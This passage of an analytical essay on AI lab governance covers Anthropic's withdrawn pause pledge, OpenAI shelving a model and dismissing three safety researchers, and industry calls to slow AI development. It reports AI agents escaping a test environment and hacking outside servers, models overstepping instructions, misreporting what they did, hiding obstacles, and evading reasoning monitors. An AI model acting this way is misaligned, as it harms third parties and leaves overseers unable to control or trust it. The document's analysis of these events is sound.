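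The value of *x* also determines whether Anthropic's original promise could have worked. If *x* is 3 and Anthropic convincingly commits to pausing, the other lab's best response is to pause too. If *x* is 5, the other lab continues and Anthropic gains nothing by pausing.

Enforcement can change the result when *x* is 5. A fine of between 1 and 2 units on any lab that continues creates an assurance game, and a fine of more than 2 makes pausing the better choice whatever the other lab does. Repetition can also help if the labs play many rounds and each pauses until the other continues, after which it always continues. If *d* is the probability of another round, pausing is worth 4/(1 − *d*) and breaking the agreement is worth 5 + 2*d*/(1 − *d*), so pausing is at least as good when *d* is 1/3 or more. This works only if each lab can see what the other did. It also fails if one round of continuing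 alone gives a lab a permanent lead, because the other lab cannot then retaliate.

### Which game are the labs playing?

In 2024 Amodei compared the decision to hold back Claude to a prisoner's dilemma, and the argument in version 3.0 about a lone pause is similar. Karnofsky disagrees with that description and does not regard the race as a coordination problem, because he thinks some companies close to the frontier would see a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity.

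Such a company might be playing a third game, in which it values both labs continuing at 3 and both pausing at 2, perhaps because it thinks the dangers are exaggerated or because a pause would leave it in second place. It would then refuse even a perfectly enforced agreement, whatever Anthropic promised, and would pause only if a government forced it to.

The labs are probably not all playing the same game, because the payoffs depend on how dangerous their leaders think AI is. A leader who expects an unsafe race to end in disaster sees little benefit in continuing alone. Convincing evidence of danger could therefore turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. In 2023, Anthropic hoped for something like this, expecting its capability thresholds to persuade other companies and governments to act. Its ambiguous test results made persuading them much harder.

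Labs also have a reason to exaggerate how uncooperative their competitors are, since it excuses their own decision to continue. A public offer to pause if named competitors did the same, with inspections, would provide better evidence of their willingness to cooperate, because each would have to accept or refuse. Anthropic's 2023 promise did not require an answer from any competitor. Critics such as the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz argue that if Anthropic's restraint depended on others joining, it should have said so clearly from the start, because that would have given other labs more reason to join. In November 2026 Amodei was calling for laws to slow AI development but still considered a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable" (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

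### Different reasons for the same decision

Amodei and the board approved version 3.0 unanimously, according to a TIME report summarized in Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, but the people involved gave different reasons for the change. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, said the company had misjudged how favourable politics would be by this point. Karnofsky, who led the revision, said it was mainly about fixing design flaws in the old policy. He did not think current models posed a high risk of catastrophe, and he had not recently lost hope of regulation.

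People can hold all these views at once, but they lead to different predictions. If competition was the main reason for the withdrawal, Anthropic would probably make a firm promise again once its competitors did. If the main reason was that rigid promises distort safety work, it would probably remain wary of them even then.

The timing partly supports a strategic explanation. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder. If the model had crossed it, Anthropic would have had to make a written case that it had reduced the risks of the model pursuing harmful goals. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed the threshold. Drafts had existed for months, so the new policy was not a sudden response to this model. But Karnofsky says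 Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the more demanding thresholds within two years, and expected that the old policy would then require a pause or something close to one.

Internal politics explains less. Staff were already discussing similar ideas in January 2025, and there is no public evidence of a group that opposed the change and lost. Karnofsky's role does suggest that the policy changed because a new person had gained influence, since he was not at Anthropic when it made the promise and began pushing for the change in February 2025, a month after joining full-time. But Cyert and March's idea of the firm as a coalition fits better, because members of a coalition can agree on what to do without agreeing on why.

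The momentum model helps explain why the change took a year. During that year, Anthropic's published policy contained a promise that the person revising the policy thought the company should not keep.

### How the old policy affected daily work

Karnofsky's account is also the best available evidence of the promise's effects inside Anthropic. He thinks the promise made the company's models better at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. The policy required strong protection against people seeking help with chemical or biological weapons, so researchers prioritized classifiers, programs that scan questions and answers for dangerous content.

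Once Anthropic had built the classifiers, engineers had to fit them into the systems that customers used and keep them fast and cheap to run. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless questions the classifiers had blocked, and decided who should get an exemption. Anthropic also had to make sure that partner companies offering its models ran the same checks. These people worked in departments with different managers and priorities. The policy gave them a common goal, and the Responsible Scaling Officer took part in decisions that might interfere with it.

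In this case the promise worked mostly by changing routines. Karnofsky thinks much of its effect came from everyone knowing that leaders supported the goal and that missing it would be embarrassing. He is unsure whether resisting these particular jailbreaks deserved so much effort.

The more demanding levels, by contrast, had vague goals that seemed out of reach, so staff could either gamble on ambitious projects or make small improvements and hope the requirements would not apply soon. Finding that a model had crossed the threshold for one of these levels could have forced Anthropic to pause. Karnofsky says this put great pressure on staff to conclude that models lacked the dangerous abilities, or that the safeguards would be adequate. He does not think the company made any unreasonable judgements as a result.

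Karnofsky has an interest in describing the old policy as harmful, since he replaced it. But it is embarrassing for a lab to admit that its risk assessments were under pressure, which makes this part of his account more credible. His account does not show that Anthropic had to drop its promise to pause. The pressure arose because the company that would have to pause also judged whether a pause was necessary. Anthropic could have kept the promise and let an independent body judge. Karnofsky replies that few organizations have enough expertise and independence, partly because many Anthropic employees have social ties to AI safety groups and could become major donors to them.

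He hopes that ambitious but achievable goals will motivate staff better than a threat to pause. The early results are encouraging, though Anthropic is assessing its own progress. One goal in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) was to find jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its reward programme for outside testers. Anthropic reported reaching it in October, almost three months early. It had also met its goal of launching new security research projects by April, though launching a project is much easier than making a model hard to steal.

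### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and version 3.0 followed the procedure for doing so. Critics base their case on what Anthropic employees had led people to believe about the policy. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, as saying that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company "to a mast", and that they were ready to pause if they could not protect their models from state-backed hackers. When another critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and accused the critic of not having read it.

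Hubinger has since said that he was describing where the limits were, not saying that they would never change. Drake Thomas, another employee, conceded that the policy's first version and many employees' statements had presented the commitments as much more ironclad than they turned out to be, and that this showed poor judgement. Thomas also accepted that the policy had played some role in recruiting people who were concerned about safety.

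The disagreement is mostly about what Anthropic owes for breaking the promise, and less about whether it should have kept it. Habryka thought the old policy was unworkable and that dropping it was right, but wanted the company to face consequences for having made the promise. Mowshowitz also preferred an open withdrawal to a quiet violation later. Both positions are reasonable. Anthropic gained trust and staff from a promise that it withdrew when keeping it started to look like a disadvantage, so outsiders should give its next promise less weight, even if the withdrawal was wise.

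The critics also suspect a commercial motive. Habryka noted that senior employees who helped write the policy had become very rich, at least on paper. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. A long pause would have threatened the value of their shares. But Anthropic's argument that safety required it to stay at the frontier led to the same decision, so it is impossible to tell from the decision alone which motive mattered more. Cases in which safety and profit conflict are better evidence, and Mowshowitz gave Anthropic credit for one of them, its refusal to back down in a confrontation with the US Department of War.

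Anthropic's delay, announced on 30 November 2026, is another possible test. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the company had put off training the model for at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) described a delay to the model's release and limits on employees' use of it. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also did not present the delay as a policy requirement, so a lab can evidently hold back a model without having promised to.

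Mowshowitz had said in April that he would publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. Six weeks is a modest delay, and Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement. The rise may have had other causes, but it doesn't suggest that investors expected the delay to be expensive. In the two-lab game, pausing alone is the worst outcome for a lab. A short pause may do much less harm to a company at or near the front, so it is weak evidence about whether Anthropic would accept a long one.

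Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about version 3.0, then became more positive. They still think that dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that a pause would have warned the public much more strongly than a report in which Anthropic calls the risk high and then justifies going ahead. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and preferred honesty about this to a promise it would not keep. They welcomed the Risk Reports, especially because these also cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. Their main reservation was that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They suggested inexpensive promises Anthropic could have made without waiting for competitors, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it releases models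 above a certain level of capability.

### Competitor clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Anthropic was one of several labs that made their safeguards depend on what other companies do. METR had suggested a clause to this effect in 2023, and the three best-known labs all had one by April 2025.

| Policy | When the clause applies | What the lab may do | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | A competitor passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Lower its required safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
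| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other developers do not adopt similar protections | Decline to adopt some of its recommended protections | No specific procedure |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Adjust its requirements | Say so publicly, avoid meaningfully raising the overall risk, and remain more protective than the competitor |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Anthropic lacks a clear lead, and some competitors lack strong safety measures | Go ahead without meeting its recommendations for the industry | Publish its reasoning, with board and trust approval if competitors' risks play a major role |

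OpenAI's clause is the easiest for outsiders to check because it applies only after a competitor has released something. Anthropic's 2024 clause allowed it to act on a forecast of what a competitor was about to do. Such forecasts can be wrong, as OpenAI's was in 2022 when it feared that Anthropic was about to release a chatbot. OpenAI also promised to stay more protective than the competitor that triggered the clause. This limits how far one careless company can lower standards, but only weakly if that company has hardly any safeguards.

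Google DeepMind's clause is the closest to version 3.0. Google DeepMind presented some protections as recommendations for the whole industry a year before Anthropic did, arguing that they do society little good unless every developer adopts them. Anthropic may have borrowed the idea, or the two companies may have reached the same answer to the same problem independently. Anthropic's retreat attracted more criticism because its original promise was stronger.

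Williams and Freund feared that other companies would use version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their commitments, and hoped that those companies would adopt Risk Reports and Roadmaps. There is no clear evidence yet that either has happened. xAI and Google DeepMind weakened their promises in August and September 2025, so version 3.0 cannot have been the cause. Competitors had published fuller frameworks by summer 2026, but this is not clear evidence that they were following Anthropic, because they also had legal deadlines to meet.

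Those laws make copying hard to identify. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic's Risk Reports contain much the same information as the reports that California law and the European code of practice call for. A competitor that published something similar might only be complying with the law. A roadmap with dated safety goals would be better evidence of copying, because it goes well beyond what existing laws require.

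## OpenAI in autumn 2026: a shelved model and three dismissed researchers

On 28 September 2026, two months before Anthropic's six-week delay, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been only weeks from release. The model had done badly in tests of alignment, meaning how well a model keeps to what its developers and users intend. On 1 October, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three members of its safety staff. The two decisions are hard to explain together because shelving the model looks cautious, while the dismissals look like a setback for some of the people who argue for caution.

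### From the break-in to the shelved model

Both decisions followed an incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI asked METR to investigate, and let researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another safety organization, examine its internal records. Their report came out in late August. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI's agents had also hacked other companies that summer, and OpenAI was still notifying the affected organizations in September.

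OpenAI had begun to change course before METR reported. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, named two signs of growing risk: the break-in and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks in the company's safety framework. OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, tightened the controls on its research systems and started rewriting its safety rules, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, concluded that Astra did meet the threshold, the first of the company's models to do so. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra within days, with stronger safeguards.

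GPT-6.1 Astra was supposed to follow in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarizes the Wall Street Journal report that first reported the cancellation, which drew on an interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. Jain said the model went beyond what people had asked it to do, using outside tools and services without checking first, and was more deceptive about what it had and had not done. It did worse than its predecessor on both counts, as Kanchwala also reported in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*.

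Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that it had also become more persistent in finishing tasks. The persistence and the first fault may well have the same cause, since an agent that keeps trying is more likely to bypass a deliberate restriction.

### What OpenAI gave up

The timing was awkward because OpenAI could have announced the model at DevDay, its annual conference for software developers, held on 29 September. Jackson (2026) noted in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that some users said they would switch to Anthropic.

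But OpenAI lost less than the word "scrapped" suggests. Jackson reported that it would keep the base model, the network that later training shapes into a product, and build future versions of GPT-6 from it. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old and remained on sale. OpenAI also had less to gain from a better product because it was already turning customers away for lack of computing power. On 11 September it had stopped taking new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because GPT-6 Astra was using so much capacity, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026).

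The replacement came in November, weeks after the planned October release. In its announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI said the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of its alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. In two tests, though, they more often failed to mention obstacles to their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI said that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, made these omissions much rarer.

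### Lawsuits and regulators

A strategic company in OpenAI's position had good reason to fear governments. In June the Trump administration had asked OpenAI to stagger the release of an earlier model, GPT-5.6, with officials approving access customer by customer (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*). AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after OpenAI announced its decision. In May the company had also published its Frontier Governance Framework, in which it explained how its practices fitted new laws in California and Europe (OpenAI, 2026). California did not sue over the Hugging Face break-in until November, but OpenAI's lawyers could have anticipated something similar.

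Suppose, with invented numbers, that releasing GPT-6.1 Astra in October would have raised the chance of a serious incident by 4 percentage points, and that an incident would cost OpenAI 1,000 units. The expected cost of the release is then 40 units. If OpenAI had plenty of computers, the better model might have earned it an extra 60 units before the next version was ready, so OpenAI should have released the model. If the shortage kept out new customers, the gain might have been only 25 units, and OpenAI should have waited. But if a second incident so soon after Hugging Face would cost 2,000 units, because a court would see internal test results that had predicted it, the expected cost rises to 80 units and OpenAI should have waited even with spare computers.

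So either the shortage or the legal danger could have been enough, and outsiders can't tell which one mattered, or whether either did. This kind of calculation also doesn't require cynicism, because it gives the same result if the 1,000 units are harm to other people and OpenAI's leaders care about that harm.

Some people suspected that shelving the model was a publicity stunt, as they had with GPT-2 in 2019. Jackson thought this unlikely to be the whole story because investors had begun to react badly to talk of unsafe models, and OpenAI must have noticed. The dismissals three days later are also evidence against it, since a company that had just shelved a model to appear cautious would hardly want to be seen dismissing safety staff in the same week. However, OpenAI may not have expected the dismissals to reach the press so quickly.

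### Did a written standard decide it?

The simplest explanation is that the model failed OpenAI's existing tests and the company followed its rules. That would be desirable organizational momentum. After the GPT-4o update of 2025, OpenAI had promised to let faults such as deception block a launch, and deception helped to block this one. Jain's comparison with the previous model also sounds like the result of a standard test rather than a judgement made just for this case.

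The momentum model requires a routine that existed before the decision, however, and OpenAI had been rewriting its framework since August. On the day it confirmed the decision, it also published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, in which it called for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run could continue and said it was still working on a framework to codify this. Its fullest public description of the process, *Managing frontier AI risk*, dates from 18 November. In it, OpenAI sets out different controls for three stages: isolated environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring when its own staff use a model, and protection against misuse and misalignment on release. It also says that stricter requirements are slowing its releases. But a description published seven weeks later can't show what the rules were in September.

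The older rules left a lot to discretion. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leaders can reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, and a board committee oversees their decisions. A model at the Critical level needs sufficient safeguards even during development, but somebody has to decide what counts as sufficient. GPT-6.1 Astra was the successor to a model at that level, so a tendency to exceed its instructions was a much more serious fault than it would have been in a weak model.

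GPT-6 Astra is a problem for this account too. On 28 September, the day OpenAI confirmed its decision, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than OpenAI's earlier models. The model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, but Robert Kirk, who leads the institute's alignment red team, still found the behaviour concerning because it also attacked targets it had described as real. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra in early September. Either its own tests missed this behaviour, or it accepted something close to what it refused at the end of the month.

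OpenAI may have used a relative standard, requiring a new model to be about as well aligned as the one it replaced. GPT-6.1 Astra fails such a test, and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly passes it despite its two worse results. A relative standard is easy to apply, but it is only as good as the model it starts from, and it can loosen over time. If each version may be up to 2 points worse than the last, five releases can lower the score by 10 points without breaking the rule, much as NASA gradually came to accept damaged O-rings. OpenAI does not seem to have published its pass marks, so this is only a guess from three models.

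The momentum model is most clearly wrong about the release. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra at the start of September and two more GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna, the week before DevDay, so by its logic the company should have shipped the next model too. But Allison expected organizations to depart from habit after an undeniable failure, and the break-in was one. OpenAI's pause in August and its decision in September make more sense as responses to the same crisis than as two separate calculations.

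### Safety staff and rivals

Beaumont reported that OpenAI's researchers had voiced the concerns behind the decision, and the head of safety systems explained it publicly. Three dismissed employees later wrote in a letter that 394 OpenAI staff had signed the July petition calling for ways to slow AI development. This suggests that people who wanted caution had more influence than in April 2025, when testers' doubts about GPT-4o had little effect.

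The politics model applies only if the researchers had opponents, and no public account describes a product manager or executive who argued for releasing GPT-6.1 Astra. Jain's role as spokesperson doesn't show who made the decision either, since a company that wants the public to believe a safety explanation will naturally have its head of safety give it. *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* (Moon, 2026) reports that on 17 September OpenAI had published further examples of troubling behaviour in tests and said that the industry could not responsibly continue at full speed for much longer. By then the company's leaders were apparently saying much the same thing as its worried researchers, so the researchers may have influenced the decision without having to defeat anyone.

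Conformity with rivals is the weakest explanation for this decision. OpenAI acted when many people in the industry were talking about slowing down, and in September it promised to work with other labs on voluntary standards. But Anthropic's delay came two months later, so OpenAI cannot have been copying it. Jackson also expected Google, Meta and SpaceXAI to use the delay to catch up, so OpenAI was not slowing down to match them.

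OpenAI did follow a rival on a related question, access for outside evaluators. NPR reported that on 12 September Altman promised to give them more, as Anthropic had. The dispute over the dismissals is largely about how OpenAI's staff should deal with those evaluators.

### The dismissals

The three researchers were Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had also worked on the investigation of the break-in, for which Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI. Wang had helped lead the company's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. Wang had also coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development until safety catches up.

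OpenAI first explained the dismissals on 1 October, when a spokesperson said an investigation had confirmed that the three "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. The spokesperson also described a pattern of misconduct. On 9 October, after the researchers had gone public, the company called their conduct a "breach of trust". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story. OpenAI told NPR that each researcher had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also gave NPR a memo in which an unnamed research leader told staff that the company "strongly"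 agreed with the three researchers' recommendations and did not dismiss people for raising concerns.

OpenAI has not said publicly what information it accuses the three researchers of mishandling. It may have fair reasons, such as protecting the researchers' privacy or not repeating the disclosure, but nobody outside the company can check the accusation without those details.

The researchers each described a different accusation. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, collected their accounts:

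| Person | Reason the person says OpenAI gave | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, with no details and nothing in writing | "Talking to METR was my job" |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organizations, with a hint that he had leaked company secrets | He shared no company secrets and removed sensitive details from documents before sending them |
| Wang | Opening an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, she had asked for its removal, and she reported the mistake within minutes |

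On 8 October Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. They wrote that the investigation of the break-in was unprecedented and that the company was still developing its internal policies as the work went on. Korbak had tried to follow the policies as they stood. Balesni had been working with other companies on a commitment to keep models' reasoning readable, so that people can monitor it for signs of bad intent. He said board members and senior executives knew about this work and supported it.

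They also denied being the source of an article in The Information on 1 September about a technique in Astra that might make the model harder to monitor. They wrote that the leak had damaged their own efforts to agree limits on such techniques with other labs, so they had no reason to want it. They had heard rumours about a shared board memo, but said OpenAI had never raised this with them.

### Enforcement or retaliation

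The two accounts overlap more than the public argument suggests. Korbak and OpenAI could agree on what he sent to METR and still disagree about whether he was allowed to send it. If the rules were changing from week to week, a manager could later find violations in what Korbak had considered ordinary work in August. In OpenAI's statement, the researchers most directly dispute the description of the policies as "clear".

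All three researchers worked on safety, which looks suspicious, but if OpenAI was looking for the source of a leak, it would have looked at safety staff first, whether or not it bore them any ill will. They had access to the most sensitive facts about the break-in and the most reasons to talk to outsiders. Wang's dismissal is harder than the other two to explain as punishment for helping METR, since the accusation against her concerned an email account. It could have been part of a broader effort to punish critics, but that wouldn't explain why OpenAI kept so many of the other 393 people who signed the petition.

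Outsiders can check one of the researchers' fears, that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending or restricting its work with METR. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the first four organizations to carry out assessments from inside the company's offices. They included METR and Apollo Research, which Balesni had helped to found.

METR's selection should lower confidence that the dismissals were a pretext for getting rid of METR, though not to zero. Suppose that a pretext and genuine rule enforcement start out equally likely. The selection might have had a probability of 0.8 if OpenAI was enforcing its rules, and still 0.3 if it wanted METR gone, because excluding METR after the letter would have looked terrible. The odds of a pretext become 0.3 to 0.8, so its probability falls from 50 to about 27 percent. These numbers are invented, and they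 concern only this one motive. OpenAI might have wanted both to keep METR and to frighten its own staff.

The protocols for the new assessments cover discussions with employees, conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. They formalize much of what Korbak had been handling by judgement. This supports the researchers' claim that the earlier rules were incomplete, and suggests that OpenAI objected more to informal contact with evaluators than to the evaluators themselves.

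Wang thought the message to remaining staff was that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups could be next. Whatever OpenAI's motive, an employee who doesn't know what the three did wrong can't be sure of avoiding it, so the safest course is to talk to outsiders less. OpenAI could reduce the fear by publishing the rule, which was one of the researchers' requests.

The same uncertainty affects their warning about monitoring. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations, which included not proceeding with developments that make frontier models harder to monitor. According to the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz quotes in a November review, the model was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The result may be unrelated to any change in design, but it is the sort of finding the three researchers used to study.

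### Can one model explain both decisions?

The strategy model can explain both decisions if OpenAI's goal that autumn was to regain control after the break-in. An AI model that exceeds its instructions and employees who share information without permission are both dangers to a company that governments are watching. Shelving the AI model and dismissing the researchers reduces the chance of another embarrassment. But the strategy model would have explained the opposite choices almost as easily. If OpenAI had kept the three researchers, an analyst could have said that it was protecting its reputation with safety staff.

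A politics model works better if it divides the safety staff into two groups than if it sets them all against the product teams. In the simpler version, the safety side would have to have won on Monday and lost by Thursday. Korbak said OpenAI's head of safety told him that the company no longer trusted him. Perhaps managers who work through the company's own channels gained authority, both over releases and over researchers who preferred to work with METR, Apollo and other labs. Such researchers would have inside knowledge and outside allies, which are Bendor and Hammond's two conditions for bargaining. This explains both decisions, but I would want evidence for the division that doesn't come from the dismissals.

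Under the momentum model, the decisions are unrelated. One part of the company ran alignment tests, another investigated how employees handled information, and both finished in the same week. This coincidence is more plausible than it sounds, because a crisis starts many procedures at once. An investigation of employees also takes time, so its end date need not depend on a test result. Imitation does not help explain the dismissals.

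The two decisions probably have different explanations. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra looks like a strategic response to the break-in, with poor test results as the immediate reason and fairly little lost by shelving it. The public evidence doesn't favour either side strongly enough to establish why OpenAI dismissed the three researchers.

### Evidence that would settle it

Several documents that OpenAI presumably has would help.

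| Missing evidence | How it would help |
|---|---|
| The pass marks for GPT-6.1 Astra, with dates | Marks set before the tests would support momentum; marks set after the results would point to strategy or politics |
| The Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and the leaders' reply | Routine approval would support momentum; a dispute that ended when someone gained backing would support politics |
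| Legal advice and revenue forecasts from September | Their use in the decision would support strategy |
| The rules on contact with evaluators in August and September | A clear rule that staff had already received would support OpenAI's account of the dismissals |
| The date and cause of the investigation into the three | A search for the source of a leak would support OpenAI; an investigation that began after they criticized the company would support them |
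| The treatment of other staff who did similar things | Equal punishment would support OpenAI; leniency towards people with fewer outside ties would support the researchers |

METR received some of the relevant messages but declined to comment to NPR. Its copies could show what Korbak sent, though not what OpenAI had told him he could send. How OpenAI treated other staff would be the most informative item on the list. Many people at OpenAI must have spoken to outside evaluators that summer, and if some of them shared as much as Korbak did and kept their jobs, a clear policy on sensitive information would not explain why he lost his.

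## Lab leaders' calls to slow AI development, July to December 2026

On Saturday 12 September 2026, about two weeks before OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, leaders of four rival labs said within nine hours of one another that AI development should slow down. The labs were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's company, formerly xAI). Their leaders did not usually agree, and Musk had lost a lawsuit against OpenAI that May.

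### The employees' letter

Many industry employees had already made a milder request. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, 1,134 of them signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Automated development means using AI systems to do the research that produces the next ones. Willison later put the number of signatures at 1,324.

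The letter's signatories wanted tools for slowing AI development but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Fortune (2026) described them as tools to use if slowing ever became necessary. It also reported that Dario Amodei and several of Anthropic's other founders had signed, as had the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company, but cautiously. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes OpenAI's statement that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future".

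### Amodei's essay and the replies

By September, Amodei thought that point had come. Amodei (2026) gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors (recursive self-improvement), and the Hugging Face break-in had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents would do. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

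He defined pacing as taking enough time to make models safe, with outsiders to confirm it, and said it did not mean halting training. His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
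3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately and asked governments to require it of other companies. Amodei said the second step would need government help because some forms of coordination were legally difficult. An agreement between competitors to delay their products can closely resemble a cartel.

Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, recorded the order of the replies.

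| Leader | Time after the essay | What the reply endorsed | What it promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | 1 hour | The essay, in three words: "Dario is right" | Nothing |
| Altman | 2½ hours | The need to pace the frontier | Evaluators with employee-like access |
| Hassabis | 9 hours | The essay's direction, with details still to work out | Nothing |

None of the three mentioned a law or suggested how much slower development should be. Hassabis now chaired Google DeepMind but no longer ran it, so even a firmer statement from him would not have committed the lab to much.

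President Trump rejected the idea within two days. On 29 September he and the leaders of major AI companies signed a voluntary accord on "Super Intelligence" at the White House. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the accord includes internal controls, internal and external audits, and board oversight, and that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord therefore supported the inspection Amodei wanted but not the slower pace.

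### The November plan

On 30 November, Amodei published a second essay proposing a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. The government could block risky training. The speed limit would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

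Amodei also wanted to leave states free to pass stricter laws in most areas and to keep companies liable for harm even when they had complied with the federal law. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the plan was poorly received outside Anthropic.

### An attempt to bind rivals

A strategic lab that wanted to slow down, but feared losing its place, would ask for a law. Amodei's description of the race supports this reading. He called a six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart. A legal requirement would let Anthropic take the same time without falling behind, at least within the United States. (He accepted that China limits how far American companies can slow down, because a delay longer than their lead would put Chinese projects ahead.)

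The labs also had reason to expect some government action anyway. The midterm elections were 51 days away, and legislators were pressing the Speaker of the House to keep Congress in session to deal with AI. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause and ban the most advanced AI. In June, the government had taken Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days (Parekh, 2026, *‘All Together Now’ in AI*). A lab that expected more such interventions could reasonably prefer a predictable law, even an expensive one. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown with terms set by others.

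However, the draft bill from Anthropic's lobbyists, which leaked in October, left out the September essay's pacing proposals. A carefully planned campaign should have included them. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's work with the federal government, said the proposals were so new that Anthropic was still working out whether and how to turn them into policy language. The lobbyists had been promoting an older set of proposals for months and had turned those into a bill at policymakers' request. This is a small case of momentum, because the lobbyists continued with their existing text after the chief executive's position changed.

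### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when companies get regulation to serve their own interests instead of the public's, for instance through rules that new competitors cannot afford to follow. David Sacks, an investor and former Trump official, raised this charge on the night of 12 September, when he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, their call for a slowdown would prove to be "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election trick. He made the same charge against the November plan.

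Other critics were suspicious for different reasons. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public and had just had two profitable quarters in a row. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Such an exemption could help companies coordinate on more than safety.

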